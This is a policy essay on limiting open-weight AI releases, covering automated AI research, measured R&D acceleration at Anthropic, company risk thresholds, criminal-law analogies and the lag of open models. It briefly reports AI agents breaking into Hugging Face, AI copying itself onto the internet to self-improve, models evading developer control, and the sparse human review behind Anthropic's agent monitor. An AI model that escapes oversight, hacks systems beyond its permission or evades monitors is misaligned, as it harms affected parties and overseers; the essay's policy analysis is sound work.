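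The worst harm is at least as bad as in biology, because an improved model might help with bioweapons, among other things. The uplift is harder to estimate, since it depends on how good the later models are. Restricting this capability would also hurt lawful users far more. A developer can leave virus research out of the training data and still have a useful model, but AI research takes skill in programming, statistics and planning experiments, and few customers would want a model without those skills.

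The defenders here are AI safety researchers, and automated research can help them too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight keeps pace. An early figure from Anthropic isn't encouraging, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic points out that safety research can take a lot of people's time but little computing power, so these shares may understate the effort.

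### A model that outgrows its tests

A developer might test a model, find that it gives little help with bioweapons, and publish the weights. Someone else could then use the model in a loop that improves it until it does help. The test result was correct at release, but it does not describe the improved model. Someone who stole a closed model could improve it in the same way.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) described a version of this danger in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. An AI agent might copy itself onto the internet and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving itself. Thieves might use stolen software to build stronger systems without assembling a skilled research staff.

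A company crosses their Threshold One when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, they argue, its staff should still thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, and should be able to detect agents that misuse its computers. A model crosses Threshold Two if agents could give it, or another AI system, catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using little computing power and only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By that point, companies should quickly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and secure their software against well-funded thieves and against the AI itself.

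Clymer and colleagues don't call for a ban on open models, and they accept that wider access might strengthen defences and spread power more evenly. But it makes little sense to guard a model's weights against the world's best hackers and then publish them. The case for keeping weights private would be extremely strong for a model that actually met Threshold Two.

Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative and say that developers might never cross Threshold Two. Their definition of little computing power is also strangely broad, since it covers anything below 100 times what frontier developers use for training. Read literally, it includes a process that needs 50 times as much as a frontier training run, which no thief could afford. A decision about open release depends on what people could do with far less computing power than a frontier laboratory has.

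### How near the capability is

Models have become good at reproducing other people's research. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. It also explains that such tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies, and most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic.

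*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured, which would include identifying the problem and putting the solution into use, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

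The share of tasks that AI does doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. If Claude writes code faster than people can check it, the code has to wait for review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Employees' estimates of their own speed are hard to believe. In April 2026, staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card reported being about four times as productive with Claude. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and gives a low-confidence guess that the effect was like staff working about 1.55 times as fast.

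METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, followed in November with an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

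Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. In September it found no sustained doubling. It reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in its card for Haiku 5.5. METR reached a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

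METR's independence makes its estimate more credible than Anthropic's, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look bigger than it was.

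### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A company can double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. Cunningham works at METR, so this work isn't fully independent of METR's assessment. In simplified form, they find that progress sustains its own acceleration when:

r · e · k > 1

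- r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithms become more efficient when a model needs less computing power to reach the same ability.
- e is the proportional rise in research effort that comes from one extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.
- k relates efficiency to capability. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about k/100 points.

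Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past data that r is about 1 and k about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points of capability. If each point raised research effort by about 15%, those 0.065 points would raise it by 1%, which would bring another 1% gain in efficiency, and the loop would sustain itself. If each point raises effort by more than that, progress accelerates on its own. If it raises effort by less, the acceleration fades unless people add more researchers or chips.

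Cunningham and colleagues put the recent speed-up at around 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sixteen gains of 9% multiply to a speed-up of about four times, which is what Anthropic's staff reported. Cunningham and colleagues consider the staff's figure very likely too high. If the speed-up were 1.55 times, as Redwood guesses, the gain would be less than 3% per point.

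However, the average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that model scores fewer than five points above Mythos 5, a doubling would exceed 15% per point. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't a whole company's. Still, the calculation shows that new data could easily reverse the September result.

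The acceleration could also run out. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical maximum, further research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts in which AI rapidly improves one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

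### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which its 2025 version defined as making two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate is consistent with her view, although METR used a different baseline and its range extends well below a factor of two. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) says that in November Anthropic promised its own report on where it stands.

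The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A company moving twice as fast as before could therefore meet Anthropic's definition and still be far from the pace OpenAI calls Critical.

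Both companies define the danger partly by their own pace of progress, which depends on their staff and chips as well as on the model. That definition makes sense for deciding how closely to guard a laboratory, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to publish weights, because the same model might greatly speed up a well-equipped company and barely speed up a group with a few dozen chips.

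### Whether computing power protects against everyone else

Alexander thinks people who download a model's weights can't do much to advance the model. In 2016 he and others objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that, if leaked, would let anyone do the work of a frontier laboratory. They didn't yet know how much training and computing power would matter. Today, he writes in Astral Codex Ten, people can use an open model "but not improve upon it".

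Spending on computing power gives his view some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. Someone who downloads a finished model avoids paying for the final run but still lacks the machines for most of the work needed to develop the next model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that new training methods have helped large models more than small ones, so a small group may gain less from the same methods.

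People can improve on published weights. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on just 1,000 worked examples, which took under half an hour on 16 chips. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition roughly doubled. The examples came from a stronger Google model, so the researchers were catching up with a frontier company, but their model was still much better than the one Alibaba had released. Experiments are also becoming cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

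METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speed-up, but this doesn't weaken Alexander's argument further, because Anthropic already had enormous computing power for its experiments and agents. The result shows that AI can make a well-equipped laboratory faster, not that it can replace the equipment. Automated research also needs a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI, the share of its research computing that went to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026.

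Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If closed laboratories are now moving twice as fast, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead used to, and a small group with downloaded weights would find it even harder to overtake them. The group's limited computing power is a good reason to doubt that it will become a frontier laboratory.

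The need for computing power is a weaker reason to trust the tests done before release. A group doesn't have to overtake Anthropic to make a published model more dangerous than its developer thought, and a loop that only rewrites the program around a fixed model needs no large training run. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss is mildly reassuring, since even its own experts raised the model's biology scores only to about the level of o3. But human researchers directed that work in 2025, so it can't show what a much better research agent would find. The need for computing power also doesn't stop a government or large company that has plenty of chips and lacks only a good model.

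### Where a limit could fall

A limit on publishing weights would keep a strong research agent away from those well-equipped groups, but it would also withhold a first-rate programming assistant from everyone else. It would not affect the systems that are speeding up research now. The acceleration METR measured came from models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026.

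The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis and writes as antirez, considers open models the mildest of AI's dangers because developers release them after testing, and usually after similar closed models have been available for some time. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a laboratory, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He also points out that an unreleased model is just a few terabytes of data, which one employee with access could leak. This is a good argument for controls inside laboratories, but it doesn't show that open release is safe. A leak is dangerous because it makes the model available much as an open release would, a comparison antirez makes himself, so deliberately publishing an equally capable model would be dangerous too.

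One practical advantage of limiting large training runs is that they need thousands of chips, which governments can count. A limit could slow the training of successors, particularly if better algorithms only help in larger models. But Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so a limit might not have prevented this speedup. It also wouldn't cover self-improvement loops that don't change the weights, or most experiments, which are much smaller than a final training run.

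The remaining option is to limit laboratories' internal use, which is the focus of most of Clymer and colleagues' recommendations. A limit could require a person to approve certain experiments, cap the computing power that agents may use, or make companies report how much research they have automated. It would affect a few rich companies but not people who use open models.

Anthropic already does some of this. In August 2026 it had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checks the agents' actions before they are carried out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 reach a human reviewer. People see so little of the agents' work that the arrangement depends on how reliably other AI systems pick out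 the worst cases. Clymer and colleagues advise companies not to rely on AI to judge evidence about safety unless they have compelling reasons to trust it.

The main difficulty is that outsiders can't see whether a company obeys. According to CSET, public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and even METR, which had unusually good access, couldn't publish most of its best evidence. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures such as its automation index. It also argues that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead, so it wants a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so.

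Inspectors inside a laboratory could also inform release decisions. If they measured how much a model sped up the company's own research, the developer would have some idea, before publishing the weights, of what another well-equipped group might gain from them. Companies that publish their models, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, could make the same measurement.

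## Limiting restrictions to activities that are already illegal

One way to keep limits on open models narrow would be to restrict only what is already illegal. This would cover making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network, which are crimes almost everywhere, but not improving an AI model, which breaks no law. People can mean very different things by this idea, even though it sounds modest enough for almost anyone to accept.

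People who want to limit restrictions to activities that are already illegal may mean that the law should punish whoever makes a weapon or breaks into a network, without restricting models. They may also want to punish anyone who supplies a tool or instructions knowing or intending that a criminal will use them. Or they may want to stop developers from publishing models with capabilities whose harmful use is already a crime. This last version is much broader than it sounds, and it is the only one that would keep a model's weights private.

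### Punishing the act

American law already punishes attempts to make biological weapons, even if no one is hurt. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), known as section 175, anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. The same penalty applies to attempts, threats and conspiracies, and to knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation get such a weapon. A lesser offence covers possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* created the main offence and states that it is not intended to restrict peaceful scientific research. Section 175 can therefore treat a registered virologist and a terrorist who grow the same virus differently, because their purposes differ.

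Under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whether hacking is a crime depends on permission rather than purpose. It is a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and take information from it, or to deliberately damage one by sending it code that its owner hasn't allowed. Attempting or conspiring to do either is also a crime. But a company can hire someone to break into its own network, and that person can type the same commands as a criminal without committing an offence.

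If the law punished only acts like these, developers could publish any model. This would change nothing, since both statutes already apply to people who use open models.

### What a supplier has to know

After the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in April 1995, American senators argued over how much a supplier must know. Within hours, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Dianne Feinstein, a senator from California, proposed up to 20 years in prison for distributing bomb-making instructions for criminal use. She read her colleagues extracts from an online "Terrorist Handbook", which described a bomb disguised as a light bulb.

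The argument was over a few words in Feinstein's original draft. The draft applied to anyone who "intends, knows or reasonably should know" that someone will use the information for a crime, as Joe Biden, then a senator, recalled in the Congressional Record (1995). Don Haines of the American Civil Liberties Union thought this wording would have made newspapers liable for describing the Oklahoma City bomb, according to the Reporters Committee's *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995).

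The proposal Feinstein brought to the Senate floor on 5 June required either intent or knowledge that someone would "likely" use the information criminally. Biden asked her to delete "likely". A federal appeals court had upheld a similar law about teaching people to make explosives, but only by reading it to require actual intent or knowledge. Biden also didn't want courts to judge a publisher's guilt by what sort of organisation it was, since an encyclopedia may explain explosives too.

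Orrin Hatch of Utah wanted to remove the knowledge standard as well and punish only people who intended a crime. Explosives companies in his state taught students and customers how to make and use explosives for mining, and he feared that prosecutors would charge them. Biden replied with an example in which a customer tells a bookseller that he wants to blow up the police officer on the corner, and the bookseller hands him a manual. The bookseller knows what the manual is for but may not care whether the officer dies. Feinstein removed "likely" and kept "intends or knows".

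Negotiators from the two chambers then dropped the clause and asked the Justice Department for a study. The department's *Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) distinguished between advocating crime, publishing lawfully obtained information to everyone, and helping another person commit a crime. The First Amendment strongly protects general publication, even of dangerous information, but gives little protection to someone who helps a particular criminal.

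Congress passed a narrower provision in 1999, now section 842(p) of the criminal code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it prohibits distributing instructions for an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them for a federal crime of violence, and also prohibits giving the instructions to a person known to intend such a crime. Biological weapons count as weapons of mass destruction under this section. The Supreme Court has since found part of the usual definition of a crime of violence too vague to enforce, so the section may cover less than it did in 1999.

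Haines had objected even to the 1995 compromise, because conspiracy law already covers people who help with a crime. The Justice Department agreed that existing laws covered some cases, but found no satisfactory basis for prosecuting other cases that worried Feinstein and Biden.

A company that publishes a model's weights will almost never commit either offence under section 842(p). It doesn't want anyone to build a weapon, and although it may be nearly certain that a few of its million downloaders intend harm, it doesn't know which ones.

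The provider of a closed model faces more legal risk than the developer of an open one, because a user may tell it exactly why he wants an answer. If the provider reads the message and keeps helping, it is in much the same position as Biden's bookseller. A law that depends on knowledge is a sensible way to judge guilt but a poor way to encourage caution, because it puts more pressure on a developer that can see what its users are doing than on one that has made itself unable to see.

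### Tools made for crime

Laws on hacking tools usually depend on what the tool is for as well as what its supplier knows. The main example is the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty with about 80 member countries. Article 6 requires members to criminalise making or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, if the person intends it for that use. The drafters considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could rarely prove a program had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every lawful product that a criminal might use, and they exempted tools for authorised testing.

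A general coding model isn't designed primarily for hacking, even if it turns out to be good at it, but a modified version might be. In 2023, someone advertised a chatbot called WormGPT on criminal forums as a tool for people who wanted to break the law. It was reportedly built on the open model GPT-J. Article 6 would plausibly cover the person who adapted and sold WormGPT, but not the developers of GPT-J.

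British law goes further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply any article, including a program or data, "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a hacking offence. That phrase is close to the wording that Biden persuaded Feinstein to drop. The maximum sentence is two years.

Read literally, section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act might make it a crime to publish model weights. The section covers data, which includes weights, and criminals already use open models, so a company that publishes a better one can hardly expect them not to use it. Prosecutors are unlikely to read the section so literally, because official guidance tells them to consider whether a tool is widely available through legitimate channels and widely used for lawful purposes. But developers then have to rely on prosecutors' restraint, which protects them less well than a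 clear law would.

Britain has also legislated directly against a type of AI model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition includes a model's weights. The maximum sentence is five years.

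Offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Britain had already made the images illegal, but not the models.

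This offence is much stricter than the American law on bomb-making instructions. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that someone who possesses such a model meant to make an image with it. Defendants who claim they didn't know what the model was have to prove both that and that they had no reason to suspect it. Such a strict rule does little harm to the public because hardly anyone has a lawful need for the tool, and the exceptions cover most who do, such as police investigators and the intelligence services. Ministers can also permit organisations to hold these models for testing.

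According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The wording of the offence supports this, since a company that publishes a general image model hasn't made or adapted it for abuse. However, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), both this offence and a parallel one on tools for making intimate images apply to companies as well as individuals.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 didn't take effect that day. At the end of July, the official legislation website still marked it as "prospective", with no starting date. Section 72 is therefore a good example of how to write such a law, but not yet evidence that such a law works.

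### Restricting a release in advance

A rule that blocks publication has to apply before there is evidence of anyone's intentions, so it must describe the capabilities it covers. Such a rule could use a description from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk" and all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't block any release.

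A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
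- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Most of California's list follows existing crimes. It covers conduct that "would" be a crime if a human did it, which avoids the problem that software can't be guilty of a crime. But the list also includes evading control, which isn't a crime, so it isn't limited to conduct that was already illegal.

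The oversight condition leaves out some serious hacking, because a criminal who directs a model closely is overseeing it. Lawyers could dispute whether the 20 minutes of human work in Anthropic's exploit test with GLM-5.3 count as meaningful oversight. Most ransomware attacks would also fall below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, although many together could easily exceed it.

SB 53 also excludes risk from information that a model outputs if people can find it in "substantially similar form" outside a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. This exclusion covers a model that repeats a virology textbook, but probably not one that reads a description of a failed experiment and identifies the mistake, because no textbook contains that particular answer. It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers a model that combines steps from a dozen published papers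 into one plan, because the plan itself isn't public even though every fact in it is.

California's wording, "other than a foundation model," means that a developer can't defend a new open model by pointing out that DeepSeek's gives the same answers. The usual measure of marginal risk allows that defense, so small increases in risk can add up. But a release limit built on California's wording would sometimes withhold a model that gives attackers nothing new.

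Even with a good definition, a criminal use can't be enough to justify restricting a capability's release, because almost every useful capability has one. A model that writes fluent letters helps fraudsters, and one that translates helps smugglers. The principle makes sense only as a filter that exempts capabilities with no criminal use. Restricting any other capability still has to be justified by tests of severity, uplift and substitutes. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties helps test for severity.

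### The case for the principle

People can obey a rule only if they can tell in advance what it covers. Legislators have defined the crimes of making biological weapons and breaking into computers, and courts have spent decades interpreting the definitions. If officials could block any model they considered dangerous, they might one day block a tool that helps the opposition win elections. A rule limited to illegal activities would exempt political persuasion, which is mostly lawful.

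Criminal laws aren't always clear, however. Security researchers complained for years that they couldn't tell what the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allowed, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. A release restriction that referred to the Act would be unclear in some of the same ways.

The principle also protects speech and research. The mining instructors in Hatch's example teach the same chemistry that a bomber needs, and Feinstein's original draft might have left them unsure whether they "should have known" about a student's bad intentions. Requiring knowledge or intent lets them teach, and it would also protect a researcher who publishes a small biology model or an exploit that proves a flaw is real.

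Punishing the criminal also puts the burden on the person who did wrong, while limits on release burden people who didn't, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. This is a strong argument for punishing the act and for punishing knowing supply, but it does little to support a release limit, even one confined to existing crimes. A hospital that has done nothing wrong still loses access to the model if its weights are withheld to prevent someone else's crime. So people who accept the principle because it is fair to the innocent should be wary of using it to justify withholding weights.

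### When punishment can't prevent the harm

In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023), David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, argued that hostile states and organised criminals already ignore the law and would ignore licence terms too. He opposed any special exemption for open models. He proposed pausing their release until developers met safety requirements, and making developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

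Foreseeability is close to the standard in Feinstein's original draft, under which a person could go to prison because of something they should have known. It is less alarming in a civil claim, where the penalty is money and courts already apply similar tests to the makers of other products. But civil damages also come after the harm, and no AI company could cover the damages from a pandemic.

Criminal penalties have a similar weakness against the worst attackers. Some expect to die, and others believe that God will reward them or that future generations will honor them. Section 175 already carries a life sentence, so anyone who tries to make a biological weapon in the United States is someone whom that sentence didn't deter. The two attempts a year in the invented example are the ones that remain after the law has deterred everyone it can, so a harsher sentence would do very little to reduce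 them.

Police can stop attackers if they find out early enough, since preparing an attack is itself a crime. In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by post, and the supplier became suspicious and alerted the authorities. Possessing the bacteria wasn't illegal at the time, so he pleaded guilty to fraud, and Congress later tightened the rules. A prosecutor would have an easier job today, but only if someone noticed the order. When an attacker plans with a downloaded model, no AI company can see the planning.

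Investigators may also fail after an attack. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States, killing five people. The FBI took nearly seven years to prepare charges against a suspect, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could file them. If the agent were contagious, the disease would keep spreading even after a quick arrest.

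Punishment works better against hackers, many of whom want money and want to avoid prison. A gang usually carries out many separate attacks, so arresting its members prevents later ones. The exceptions are hackers whom a government protects or employs. In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer over the WannaCry attack, but he has never stood trial. Deterrence probably works best on the opportunists in Commey's model, who have the most to lose if caught.

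An accident may cause harm without anyone having committed a crime. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their actions would plainly have been a crime if a person had done the same deliberately. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, an agent can't stand trial, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. OpenAI might owe damages for carelessness, but that is a civil matter. The same gap exists in biology, since section 175 wouldn't apply to a student who followed a model's advice for an innocent experiment and accidentally released a dangerous virus.

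### The three capabilities compared

The table applies each version of the principle to the three capabilities.

| Capability | Punish only the act | Also punish knowing or intentional supply | Restrict release where the harmful use is a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon guidance | Covers making or possessing a weapon, and attempts. Fails if nobody finds the attacker in time. | Covers someone who instructs a known plotter. Misses a developer that publishes for everyone. | Can cover models that give expert help with weapons. Some vaccine researchers lose access to the weights. |
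| Cyber-attack assistance | Covers unauthorised access and damage. Works best where police can reach the attacker. | Covers tools made mainly for hacking. Rarely covers general coding models, though the British wording is broad. | Can cover models that write exploits or run whole attacks. Authorised testers and investigators lose them too. |
| Automated self-improvement | Covers nothing, because the research is lawful. | Covers nothing, because there is no crime to assist. | Covers nothing, unless the model also has another restricted capability. |

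Limiting restrictions to illegal activities works best when an output is illegal no matter who produces it. Images of child sexual abuse come closest to this, so Parliament could ban models adapted to make them with little effect on lawful users. Biological weapons are also illegal for everyone, but much of the knowledge behind them is useful for vaccines. A release limit would therefore hinder some lawful users, though vetted access to a closed model could serve most of them.

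Hacking is harder because the same output can be legal or illegal depending on who asked for it. An exploit for a hospital's database is a useful test if the hospital ordered it and a crime if it didn't, but the code doesn't show whether the hospital agreed. A user can tell a downloaded model that he owns the target computer, and the model can't verify this. The user could also remove any identity check built into the software around the weights.

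A company that runs a closed model is better able to check whether a customer has permission to test a system. It can confirm that the customer is a registered business, ask for the contract, or have the customer place a file on the target website to show that they control it. These checks aren't perfect, even when humans make them. In 2019 two security testers broke into a courthouse in Iowa at the request of the state's court administration, but the local sheriff arrested them because he didn't think the state had the right to authorise the break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

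Unauthorised hacking is already a crime, but that doesn't settle whether an open-weight model should be able to write exploits. A rule for open weights has to make that capability available to everyone or withhold it from everyone. The choice has to be based on evidence about how much the capability helps attackers and defenders, and how quickly people patch their software.

The principle would leave self-improvement unrestricted, because no statute forbids researchers from automating AI research or publishing systems that do it. A supporter could reply that if an improved model becomes good at designing viruses, a rule about viruses will apply to it. That defense works when a company tests the improved model before publishing it, but not when someone improves a downloaded model in private. Many people will dislike this result, especially those who worry mainly about AI escaping human control,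 because the principle exempts the capability they fear most.

Legislators could make some of this research illegal, as the British Parliament did with image generators that existing law didn't cover. But Parliament was extending a ban on certain images to the tools for making them, and there is no similar crime to extend to AI research. Legislators would have to decide which experiments are too dangerous, with little evidence and no settled definition. Restricting only what is already illegal was appealing because it spared them that decision.

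## How long a restriction can hold

A company that withholds a model's weights prevents misuse only until someone else publishes a model that can do the same things. In 2026 the best open models were usually four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The value of a delay that short depends on what defenders can finish in the meantime.

### How a capability spreads

Suppose a company trains the first model that can reliably write exploits and keeps it on its own servers. Its rivals can still train their own, and the cost falls every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues put the fall in the training needed for GPT-2 at 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Newer chips also provide more computing power for the same money.

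Running a model gets cheaper too. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimates that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in the three years to July 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Competition from open models caused some of that drop, so the technology itself improved less than the prices suggest.

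Rivals also benefit from knowing that something is possible. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, thinks R1 took about a tenth of the computing power that o1 did, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how methods leak as researchers change jobs, gossip and piece together what other companies have done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure, within seven months of its release.

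Distillation copies a model more directly, by training another model on its answers. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, not far below R1's 79.8%, but the smallest scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company match a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for one narrow skill, which may be all an attacker wants.

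However, copying a skill this way requires getting the better model to demonstrate it. If a closed model refuses to write exploits for strangers, they can't train their own model on its exploits. Long attacks are probably harder to copy than short answers, because a model learns long tasks largely through its own trial and error.

Someone could also steal the weights. The files for Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware), so they would fit on a portable drive. Or a single company in another country may publish an equivalent model, which would end the restriction for everybody.

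### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI calculated that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on this index between January and late May 2026. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

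The four-month figure is imprecise. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI released the same week. The open models were also 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that much progress, so the lag would be about twice as long if measured by OpenAI's pace alone.

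AISI measured open models' lag behind the leading models in hacking at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was about four months behind in hacking and six in general ability. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated a general lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

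These averages hide large differences between skills. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them, as Axios reported. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models in hacking tests by the British and American institutes, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Restricting models that find known flaws might therefore already be pointless, while restricting models that write difficult exploits could still delay attackers.

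Public tests may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months might be nearly eight. But people who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosting companies, and a model scores worse than it should if the company runs it badly. AISI's tests of untuned open models probably also underestimated them slightly.

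AISI warns against applying its figures to other abilities. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was also a few months behind in biology, which suggests a similar lag, but this result covers only one model.

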